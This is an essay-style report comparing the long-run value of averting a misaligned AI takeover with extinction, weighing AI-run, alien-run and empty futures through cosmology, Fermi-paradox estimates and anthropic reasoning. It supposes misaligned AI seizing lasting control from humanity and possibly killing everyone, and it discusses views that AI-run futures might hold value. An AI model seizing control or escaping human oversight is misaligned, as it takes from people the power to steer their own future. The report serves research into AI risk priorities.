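# The value of averting AI takeover when AI successors or alien civilizations would fill the future

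## What is averting a takeover being compared with?

Misaligned AI has aims that differ from what its builders wanted, or would want on reflection. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI takes lasting control of the future from humanity, whether or not humans die out. People who work to prevent a takeover often justify their work by its effects over billions of years. They argue that humanity's descendants could spread to other galaxies and fill them with good lives, and that a takeover would prevent this, losing almost all the value the future could hold.

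The value of averting a takeover depends on what would happen otherwise, and this argument rests on comparing a human future with an empty one, in which nobody uses the stars. But an AI able to take Earth from humanity might go on to use the galaxies for its own ends, and what it built could be good, bad or worthless. If nothing from Earth ever spread through space, civilizations that began elsewhere might eventually use the same galaxies.

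An engineered pandemic that killed every human and a misaligned AI that did the same would be about equally bad for the people who died, but the difference billions of years later could be huge. The pandemic would leave nobody on Earth to launch space probes (unless another intelligent species evolved), so the galaxies would stay empty or go to aliens. The AI would survive, and it might take the galaxies for itself and defend them against any aliens who arrived. That would make the AI disaster worse if aliens would do something worthwhile with the space and the AI would not, but the pandemic would be worse if no aliens were coming and the AI's civilization had some value.

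### Takeover, extinction and the four end states

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether people who care about the long run should work only on existential risk, describes a superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps Homo sapiens in existence much as humans keep giant pandas. Humans might also die out after passing the future to successors who did everything with it that humans had hoped for. The paper therefore treats human extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

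An AI takeover does not obviously count as an existential catastrophe under the standard definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines such a risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A misaligned AI is intelligent and originates from Earth, so a takeover does not meet the first condition as long as the AI survives. It meets the second only if the AI's future falls far short of what was possible, which may well be true but needs a separate argument.

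Four end states cover most of what could happen to the resources humanity might have used:

- Human-guided: people, or successors they chose and would endorse, steer what Earth's civilization does. AI may do nearly all the work, so long as it serves their aims.
- AI-run: misaligned AI has taken over, spreads through space and uses what it reaches for its own ends.
- Alien-run: nothing from Earth expands, and civilizations from elsewhere claim the region.
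- Empty: nothing from Earth expands, and nobody else comes.

A pandemic that kills everyone leaves space to aliens or to nobody. A takeover leads to an AI-run future only if the AI expands. An AI that did not expand, or that destroyed itself, would also leave space to aliens or to nobody. Mixed outcomes are possible too, since a human-guided or AI-run civilization might meet aliens and have to stop expanding at a border.

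A human-guided future is not necessarily good. In *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, Althaus and Gloor (2019) complain that discussions of the future tend to offer a choice between extinction and utopia. They note that survival may fall well short of utopia, and that the amount of suffering could vary tremendously among outcomes in which humans go extinct. Even *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* begins by admitting that future humans might have terrible lives they cannot escape, or that humane values might have little control over events.

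### The reachable universe

The prize in all four cases is the reachable universe, the region that probes leaving Earth could ever get to. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so the gaps between distant groups of galaxies will eventually grow too fast for even light to cross.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far humanity's influence could reach. He measures distances by where galaxies are today, so the figures don't grow as space expands. On that measure, light that set out at the Big Bang could travel at most 62.9 billion light years, given infinite time. It has covered 46.4 billion of those in the 13.8 billion years since, and this distance is the radius of the observable universe. A signal leaving Earth now can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion light years. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so humanity could affect (16.5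 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the volume of the observable universe.

That small fraction still contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. This is an upper limit, since nothing with mass travels at the speed of light. Probes that averaged a tenth of light speed would cover a tenth of the radius and reach only a thousandth of the matter. Delay matters much less than speed. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, so by Ord's figures waiting a million years would lose around 0.02% of the total, and waiting a billion years around 20%.

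Aliens well beyond humanity's reach could still claim some of the galaxies humanity left unused. A light-speed probe launched today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, so probes from two civilizations could reach some of the same galaxies if the civilizations are now less than 33 billion light years apart.

All of these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If the expansion turned out not to accelerate, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies a civilization could reach. An expanding civilization would eventually meet others, however rare they were, and each would get a finite region of space, so the possibility of aliens would matter more.

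### Why the use of space dominates the stakes

Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who enjoys it. On this view, a happy life counts the same in the year ten billion as it does now, and the same in another galaxy as on Earth. Nearly all the lives that could ever exist would be far from Earth and far in the future.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many lives are forgone by delaying colonization of the Virgo Supercluster, the local collection of galaxies, which has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around a single star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support about 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster about 10³⁸, so every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, assuming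 ten billion biological humans around each star instead still gives 10²³ lives per century.

Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of the speed of space colonization. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could affect would last years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

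In that paper, safety means the probability that colonization eventually occurs. A takeover fits this definition awkwardly, because a misaligned AI that spreads through space does colonize it. The argument also depends on the resulting lives being worth living. Bostrom thought this assumption was undemanding, because any civilization advanced enough to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least minimally good conditions for its members. That reasoning is fairly persuasive for a civilization guided by humans, but much less so for an AI with unknown aims, which might be able to provide good lives without having any interest in doing so.

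The end states therefore differ partly in how many resources each civilization holds and partly in what it does with them. Value per unit of resources is how much good, net of bad, a civilization produces from a given amount of matter and energy, and it is negative if suffering outweighs everything good. It depends on both the civilization's aims and its efficiency. For example, according to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. The comparison is simplest if all civilizations able to travel between galaxies use matter about equally efficiently, because then only their aims make their value per unit differ.

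Suppose humanity would have claimed an amount R of resources and made v(human) from each unit. An expanding AI would claim the same R and make v(AI) from each unit. If nothing from Earth expanded, aliens would eventually claim a share s of R, the recovered share, and make v(alien) from each unit. Then:

Loss from takeover by an expanding AI = R × [v(human) − v(AI)]

Loss from extinction that leaves no successor = R × [v(human) − s × v(alien)]

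The familiar argument sets v(AI) and s to zero, and the two losses come out equal. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a post introducing alignment to effective altruists, stated the first of these zeros outright: in most futures under a single controlling AI, resources that could have created well-being are nearly all wasted "as paperclips or whatever", even if the AI itself is conscious. (The paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the stock example of a misaligned AI.)

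The ranking depends on the values assumed. If v(human) is 1 and, purely for illustration, aliens would recover half the resources and use them 60% as well as humans, then extinction without a successor loses 0.7 R. A takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value loses the full R. If the AI does 40% as well as humans, the takeover loses 0.6 R, slightly less than extinction. If the AI does more harm than good, at −0.5 per unit of resources, the takeover loses 1.5 R, which is worse than an empty universe.

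The same issue arises in more formal treatments. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the benefit of an action x, compared with a baseline b in which one's time or money goes to waste, into two terms:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if the world does avoid it. The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving the future if catastrophe is avoided. The first term multiplies the change in P by K_b, which is correct if catastrophe has an expected value of zero. If catastrophe instead has an expected value C, and the action does not change C, the term becomes (Pₓ − P_b) × (K_b − C). We can always choose a scale on which a given catastrophe has a value of zero, but a pandemic and a takeover can't both be zero on that scale if they would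 be followed by civilizations with different expected values.

How much this matters depends on how close one's ethics is to the total view. Bostrom's argument also works for people who value friendship or beauty as well as happiness, provided that some significant part of what they value keeps adding up as numbers grow and that they do not discount the future too steeply. But it fails if value has a low upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes bounded views on which the value of an outcome is f(total well-being), where f always rises but never passes some limit. If the limit is low, a happy civilization of a hundred billion people may already be near it, and it hardly matters who gets the other 20 billion galaxies.

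This report compares outcomes only by their long-run impartial value. People alive now have their own reasons to avert a takeover, because it might kill them or leave them powerless. Those reasons hold regardless of what aliens or AIs would later do with distant galaxies.

### How the question developed

Bostrom wrote in a footnote to his 2003 paper that the bigger the region one considers, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have colonized significant parts of it before humans arrive. Galaxies that aliens already hold reduce what humanity can gain. He didn't mention galaxies that aliens would take later if humanity failed, which reduce the loss from failure. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, linked the argument to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many places for them to arise.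 Peter worried that people who had not thought carefully about the paradox might overestimate the chance that others already occupy most of the universe.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, compared humans, rogue AI and extraterrestrials as possible colonizers of the same region, and asked which would cause the least suffering. Bostrom originally used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue for caring about the long-term future typically mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion. The phrase therefore covers both a pandemic that kills everyone, which is failed expansion, and an AI-run cosmos, which is at best flawed expansion, even though these outcomes may differ greatly in value.

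In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which misaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. Work on the possibility that aliens would fill the future became quantitative at about the same time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* builds on models by Jay Olson from 2015 and by Robin Hanson and colleagues from 2021, and draws on approaches that Lukas Finnveden applied in 2019 and Olson and Ord in 2022. In this literature, "grabby" civilizations are those that expand at a large fraction of light speed and visibly change the space they control.

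Since 2024 the argument has focused more on the AI-run future. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the belief that such a future would have very little utilitarian value, and attributes much of that belief to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, argues against the idea that futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If futures in between are common, some AI-run futures might be among them. An essay from the research organisation Forethought considers deliberately handing control to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that the default future will probably be highly suboptimal anyway, so a handover only has to be better than that. It also argues that people could agree to let present values govern the space around Earth while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible.

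## Are there expanding alien civilizations within reach?

Humans have found no sign of alien civilizations. Nobody has detected an alien signal, no settlers or probes seem to have reached the solar system, and distant galaxies look unaltered. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) calls this the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were.

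The best evidence about civilizations in distant galaxies comes from a search for waste heat. A civilization that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would have to give off that energy as infrared radiation. Astronomers on the Ĝ survey examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few in which one could be using more than half.

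Aliens we can't see yet might still matter to the comparison, because they could take galaxies that humanity would otherwise have used. We see distant galaxies as they were when their light set out, so a civilization that began expanding two billion years ago in a galaxy five billion light years away would be invisible from Earth today. Even a civilization that starts expanding today could take some of the galaxies humanity would have used, if it starts within 33 billion light years of Earth. A sphere of that radius holds about 36% of the observable universe.

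### Why an empty sky need not be surprising

People often use the Drake equation to estimate how common aliens are. It calculates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per planetary system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how long a civilization stays detectable. Most users enter one best guess per factor, and the answer is often so large that our failure to detect any civilizations seems paradoxical.

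Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using single best guesses for uncertain factors. Suppose the chance of a civilization at a given star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of there being none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a few low draws can leave the galaxy empty.

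They then did the same with the Drake equation itself, using ranges that reflect what scientists know about each factor. N had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Accounting for it raised the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference. The high figures come from the apparent absence of alien settlement in our part of the galaxy.

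Nearly all of this depends on how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They count humanity as alone in the observable universe if N is below 10⁻¹⁰. If life began on every habitable planet, N would be 10⁻⁵ even with every other factor at the bottom of its range. So for us to be alone, life has to begin on fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000, and usually far fewer. Anyone sure that life begins more often than that would have to reject the 38%.

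The wide range of estimates for how often life begins seems defensible. Nobody knows how the first self-copying chemistry arose, and the rates of such processes can fall exponentially with the size of the molecules involved. Life appeared fairly early on Earth, but this is weaker evidence that life begins easily than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets where life appeared.

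Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which life on habitable planets arises, evolves, and dies out or reaches a space age at random. They find that for some possible parameter values, we would be unlikely to have made contact by now. They conclude that if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical, we should probably expect to have had no contact.

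Neither calculation quite establishes whether expanding civilizations are within reach. The Drake equation includes civilizations that will never expand and leaves out those that will arise a billion years from now and could still occupy galaxies. Even if the chance of contact is low, there could be many aliens too far away for us to detect.

### The argument from humanity's early arrival

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, conclude that the universe is much more crowded. They start by arguing that humans appeared suspiciously early, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

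Suppose that getting from dead matter to a technological species takes n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one hard step in time T is then proportional to T, and the chance of completing all n in order is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. (Cancer researchers use the same model, since a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.)

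Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets that complete every hard step, the steps and the habitable period left over at the end all have the same average length, however difficult each step was. About 1.1 billion years of Earth's 5.4-billion-year habitable window remain, or roughly a fifth, which suggests four hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which by the same reasoning suggests more than twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

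About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, the power law implies that almost all civilizations appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

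Expanding alien civilizations could explain why humans appeared so early. These civilizations fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in the space they hold, so any civilization that finds itself in an empty region must have appeared before the expansion reached it. Compared with other civilizations that appeared in time, humans are not especially early.

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fit each one to something we can observe. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. To estimate how often expanding civilizations appear, they assume that today's date is a typical one for such a civilization to begin. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. If aliens spread at a tenth of the speed of light, we would see them for billions of years before they arrived, and their territory would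 cover large parts of the sky. At nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after becoming visible, so a civilization like ours would rarely see them before they arrived. Speeds below a third of light speed fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that aliens expand at more than half of light speed.

With these values, expanding civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and a civilization from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15% of those in the reachable universe. If Hanson and colleagues are right, nearly all of the reachable galaxies would go to alien civilizations, whatever happens with AI.

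In this picture, there is about one expanding civilization per million galaxies, so our being alone in the Milky Way is very weak evidence about whether aliens will compete for other galaxies.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

When Hanson and colleagues treat our date as typical, they already rely on a rule about what to infer from being a particular observer. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and the estimated number of aliens depends more on that choice than on most of the astronomy.

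*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) introduces the main options with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails they wake her again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were drawn at random from all actual observers in some chosen class. She would wake up whichever way the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the result and the answer is 1/2.

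Under the self-indication assumption, she should reason as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. The three possible awakenings (Monday with heads, Monday with tails, Tuesday with tails) are equally likely, so she should assign heads a probability of 1/3. Her existence is evidence for tails because tails leads to more awakenings like hers.

Suppose two theories about the origin of life seem equally plausible, but one implies a hundred times as many civilizations like ours. Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't favour either theory, as long as the universe is large enough to contain a civilization like ours in both cases. Under self-indication, the theory with more civilizations gets a hundred times the weight, so our existence alone raises its probability from 50% to 100/101, or about 99%.

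Many people find it hard to accept self-indication, which treats a theory as more likely the more observers it implies. In a story by Bostrom, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the cosmos. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since one theory implies a trillion times as many observers and must therefore be a trillion times as likely. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes this kind of result as apparently absurd. But Neal also points out that the Doomsday Argument is difficult to refute without self-indication. That argument infers that humanity will probably end soon, because otherwise we would be unusually early among all humans who ever live. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, examined several arguments for self-indication and judged them flawed or inconclusive.

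Self-sampling has its own problem, because the probabilities can change depending on whether a person counts as a random draw from all humans, all members of young civilizations, or all conscious beings anywhere. I don't think the argument between the two rules is settled, so it makes sense to look at what follows from each.

### How the empty sky limits the number of aliens

If expanding civilizations were too common, they would have taken almost all of space by now, and hardly any civilizations like ours could have appeared. Because we know that our region is empty, self-indication does not favor a universe with as many aliens as possible.

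Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, put this into a formula. Let γ be the rate at which human-level civilizations appear in empty space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand, v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s a constant that depends on the history of the cosmos. The number of civilizations that appear today and find themselves in empty space is proportional to

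γ × exp(−γ q v³ s)

The exponential is the fraction of space that no civilization has taken yet. If we write x for γqv³s and hold q and v fixed, the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to x × exp(−x). That number rises with x until x reaches 1, when 37% of space is still free, and then falls.

The result of the hundredfold comparison now depends on how crowded the two universes are. Each row below starts with equal probability for both theories, then applies self-indication and accounts for the fact that no expanding civilization occupies our region.

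| x in the sparse theory | x in the crowded theory | Space still free in the crowded theory | Probability of the crowded theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37% | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the crowded universe produces a hundred times as many civilizations per unit of empty space as the sparse one, but it has so little empty space left that nearly all civilizations like ours are in the sparse one. Self-indication therefore raises the probability of a universe with many expanding civilizations and a fair amount of room between them. If γ could have any order of magnitude over a very wide range, the formula implies that aliens hold on average about half of space today.

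The same reasoning lowers the estimated chance that humanity will expand. There can be many more civilizations like ours if few of them expand, so Olson and Ord find that self-indication multiplies the probability of each value of q, the chance that a civilization like ours expands, by 1/q. Someone who began with equal confidence in a q of 10% and a q of 90% would end up 90% confident in the lower figure. Only a successful launch would undo this update, not a survey that finds no aliens.

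Olson and Ord interpret this as a warning about human survival, because it raises the probability of every independent danger that stops civilizations in general from expanding. Those dangers include extinction with no successor, but not takeover by a misaligned AI that then spreads through space, since that still counts as expansion from Earth. So the argument gives extra reason to expect the alien-run and empty end states, but not an AI-run one.

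Slow expansion also leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed were equally likely would become 99.9% confident in the slower one. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would cancel this shift, but nobody has worked out how close existing surveys come to being perfect. Olson and Ord treat the prediction of low speeds as a test of their approach. If very fast spacecraft start to look practical, either their cosmology or their use of self-indication is wrong.

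### Acting without settling the probabilities

Armstrong himself thinks we should ask what to do, rather than which probabilities are correct. For example, suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

Since she can't tell her awakenings apart, whatever she decides on one day she will also decide on the other. If she pays £p each time, she loses p if the coin landed heads, and gains 1 − p twice if it landed tails. A Beauty who adds up the gains of all her waking selves expects

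½ × 2(1 − p) + ½ × (−p) = 1 − 3p/2

so she should buy at any price below 67p. That is how someone who gave tails a probability of 2/3 would bet. A Beauty who cares about the average gain expects ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × (−p) = ½ − p, so she should pay no more than 50p, like someone who gave tails a probability of 1/2.

Anthropic decision theory extends this to agents who are not identical. People who use it keep the ordinary probabilities, such as 1/2 for the coin, and choose as if they were also choosing for everyone whose decision is linked to theirs. For a total utilitarian, the result resembles self-indication. If a crowded universe contains a hundred times as many civilizations facing our choice as a sparse one, a good policy does a hundred times as much good there. It then makes sense to choose the policy that works best in the crowded universe, even if the probability that we live in one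 is only 50%.

Whether to count the linked decisions of distant civilizations depends on one's decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so its followers would ignore those decisions. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, so its followers would include them. Armstrong notes that a follower of evidential decision theory who uses self-sampling will generally act like a follower of causal decision theory who uses self-indication, even though the two may assign different probabilities.

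### Cook's model

In a 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook applied these approaches to a single model with eight uncertain quantities. Four describe how hard it is for life to reach our level: the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the time that easier steps take, and the chance of passing any one-off hurdles. The longest time that any planet stays habitable and the hostility of the early universe determine where and when life can exist. The last two quantities are the fraction of civilizations that expand and how fast they do so.

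Cook chose three sets of starting assumptions, one optimistic about how often life arises, one pessimistic and one balanced. The balanced set gives about a 50% chance that fewer than one civilization arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. He then accounted for when humans appeared, how long Earth has been and will remain habitable, and the absence of visible expanding civilizations.

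Under self-indication, he weighted each possible world by the number of civilizations that would observe what we do. Under self-sampling, he divided that number by the number of all civilizations that had not yet expanded, so worlds where our observations are typical get more weight. The table gives the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, except in the two rows for anthropic decision theory, where the figure is instead the weight to give that possibility when making decisions.

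| Approach | Optimistic about life | Balanced | Pessimistic about life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of approach matters far more than the starting assumptions do. With self-indication, or with anthropic decision theory and total utilitarianism, the reachable universe will almost certainly contain many expanding civilizations. Finnveden found the same in 2019. With self-sampling and the balanced assumptions, there are probably none. The choice of reference class matters little here, since also counting the inhabitants of expanding civilizations only raises the 85% to 89%.

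Self-indication and anthropic decision theory both imply that there are aliens, but they give different worlds the most weight. In one world that self-indication weights heavily, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe. They spread at 80% of the speed of light and already hold 22% of space. Only 2.5% of civilizations like ours ever expand, and an expanding civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the reachable universe.

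A total utilitarian using anthropic decision theory also has to consider how much is at stake in each world. Cook multiplies the number of civilizations like ours by the fraction that expand and by the volume each one gets. Each gets little volume in a very crowded universe, while few civilizations are making the choice in an almost empty one. In his example of a high-stakes world, about 150 expanding civilizations arise per observable-universe volume, and 90% of civilizations like ours expand. One from Earth would get 31% of the reachable universe, about half of what it could cover at its speed if there were no others. Probably none of the others would become visible from Earth for another 20 billion years.

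I think this is the most important scenario in the model for someone who cares about the far future on total utilitarian grounds. It has enough neighbours to make the empty end state unlikely, but they are far enough apart that the fate of Earth's civilization affects an enormous region. The universe Hanson and colleagues describe also has enough neighbours, but they leave humanity only a very small region.

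Cook's weights assume that civilizations leave each other alone once they meet. If they were very likely to fight over everything and destroy resources in the process, a total utilitarian would have more reason to act as if there were no aliens. Good opportunities for trade would give an average utilitarian more reason to act as if there were aliens, because influence over one civilization could then improve what others do with their resources.

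### The dispute over long-lived stars

Hanson and colleagues also relied on a form of self-sampling, yet they concluded that aliens are common. Cook thinks they changed the class of observers halfway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, and then called humanity early compared with civilizations on all planets, including planets that last trillions of years.

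According to Cook, the puzzle of why we are early gets weaker if we use the same reference class throughout. Humans are not especially early among civilizations on planets like Earth, because such planets stop producing new civilizations within about 50 billion years, when stars have stopped forming. If we instead compare ourselves with civilizations on all planets, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet suggests that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are not really habitable. This is because, with five hard steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is 100,000 times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for five billion. If there are few hard steps or long-lived planets are not habitable, we no longer need aliens to explain why we are early.

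Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022). He agrees that few hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain why we appeared so early, and says the original paper acknowledged this. But he objects that Cook's starting assumptions favour those explanations. Cook's three sets of assumptions have medians of zero, one and three hard steps. Their median for the longest habitable time is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion years. A deadline set by expanding aliens would remove most of the reason to infer that planets are short-lived, so Hanson still considers it a viable alternative.

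Cook tested wider assumptions. The chance of being alone under self-sampling fell from 85% to 58% when he used a median of 500 billion years for the longest habitable time. It was 59% when he spread his starting assumptions evenly over wide ranges and required that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years.

I think Hanson and Cook are both partly right. Hanson is right that the 85% depends heavily on doubts about whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable. Most of these stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim, so their planets must orbit close to stay warm. Such planets may keep one side permanently facing the star, and flares may expose them to intense radiation. But Cook is right that even if long-lived planets are habitable, self-sampling supports much less confidence in aliens than the original paper suggested.

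The dispute doesn't matter under self-indication, which makes aliens nearly certain whether or not red dwarfs have habitable planets. Someone who can't choose between the two rules and weights them equally would put the chance of expanding aliens at about 57% if self-sampling gives an 85% chance of being alone, or about 70% if it gives a 59% chance. Those figures are crude, but they seem more reasonable to me than being sure either way.

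### Civilizations that are hard to see

Hanson and colleagues assumed that an expanding civilization visibly changes the space it holds. They also mention that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we could no longer infer from the empty sky that aliens expand quickly, and astronomers might find faint circular borders where alien territory ends.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this idea for industry that AI runs without its makers. Such a civilization could spread widely without being bright in the infrared. The Ĝ survey's failure to find any obviously transformed galaxies would then show that conspicuous civilizations are rare, but not how many quiet ones there are. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) suggests, more speculatively, that advanced civilizations might gather close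 to the black hole at the centre of the galaxy, where time passes more slowly, and avoid revealing themselves because good orbits are scarce and worth fighting over.

If alien civilizations could expand without our seeing them, that would matter most to people who use self-sampling. Cook also ran his model without assuming that we would have seen an expanding civilization elsewhere, only that we are not inside one's territory. Under self-sampling, with the evenly spread assumptions and planets habitable for at least 30 billion years, this lowered the chance that we are alone from 59% to 40%. Under self-indication it made no real difference, because the model already implied that aliens were almost certainly there.

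## How much of humanity's share would aliens claim if nothing from Earth did?

Aliens can reduce what is at stake on Earth in two ways. They may already hold a galaxy when probes from Earth arrive, in which case humanity could not have claimed it. Or the probes may arrive first, but aliens would have taken the galaxy later if the probes had never set out.

Suppose Earth's probes could reach 100 galaxies, but aliens already hold 95 by the time the probes arrive, so humanity gets five. If humanity had died out, aliens would eventually have taken about three of those five, and the rest would have stayed empty forever.

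The 95 galaxies reduce R, the resources humanity would have claimed. R multiplies the losses from extinction and takeover equally, so it doesn't affect which is worse. The recovered share, s, is three out of five. It reduces only the loss from extinction, because an expanding AI would take the five galaxies itself.

### Finnveden's simulation

Lukas Finnveden's 2019 model gives roughly those numbers. He started with the rate at which Earth-like planets form. Star formation peaked a few billion years after the Big Bang and has since declined. Rocky planets need heavy elements made by earlier generations of stars, so he put the peak for Earth-like planets about 2 billion years after the peak for stars. He assumed that, on planets where a civilization arises, it takes around 4.55 billion years to do so, as it did on Earth, give or take a billion.

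Expanding civilizations send out probes at 80% of the speed of light. The expansion of space gradually slows a probe relative to the galaxies around it, so the probes stop every 300 million years or so to gather energy and speed up again. Compared with the volume that Earth can reach now, a civilization that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much, and one that sets out 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% as much.

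The largest uncertainty is f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an expanding civilization. Finnveden started with a very wide distribution for f, adapted from Sandberg and colleagues, and narrowed it from both ends. If n planets were old enough and close enough for their probes to have reached the Milky Way by now, the chance that none of them produced an expanding civilization is (1 − f)ⁿ. Because n is enormous, the absence of such probes rules out all but very small values of f. He then weighted each remaining value by the number of civilizations like ours it implies, as the self-indication assumption requires, which leaves the smallest values with negligible weight. The remaining range is fairly narrow, and within it expanding civilizations are about as common as the absence of probes allows.

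Finnveden then simulated a sphere of about 400 billion galaxies, represented by 100,000 random points, for the first 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Whoever reaches a point first keeps it. On average, aliens already hold 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's probes arrive. Of the other 5%, aliens would eventually take 64% if Earth sent nothing, and 36% would stay empty. By Ord's figures, probes at 80% of light speed could reach around 10 billion galaxies. Humanity would therefore get about 500 million, including 180 million that nobody else would ever use.

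These averages cover a wide range of outcomes. At the median value of f, Earth gets only 0.5% of its reachable region, and aliens would eventually take nearly all of that. The average is ten times higher because Earth gets far more in some sparser universes, where much of humanity's share would stay empty if nothing from Earth claimed it. The recovered share is weighted by the number of galaxies humanity gets, so these universes pull it down to 64%, below the figure for a typical universe.

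Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory to self-indication, but he gets the same practical result from both because, for a total utilitarian, both give a universe more weight the more civilizations in it face our choice. Self-indication does this by raising the universe's probability, and anthropic decision theory does it by counting how often the choice is made there. Armstrong pointed out one exception, which is that self-indication strongly favours theories on which life needs conditions almost exactly like Earth's and always appears when they are met, while anthropic decision theory also counts agents who reason as humans do but evolved somewhere quite different.

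### Where the 64% and the 70% come from

In his summary, Finnveden splits the remaining 5% differently, with about 70% going to aliens and 30% staying empty. Later writers have used both versions. The 36% figure for the empty share is better to quote because it comes directly from his main simulation.

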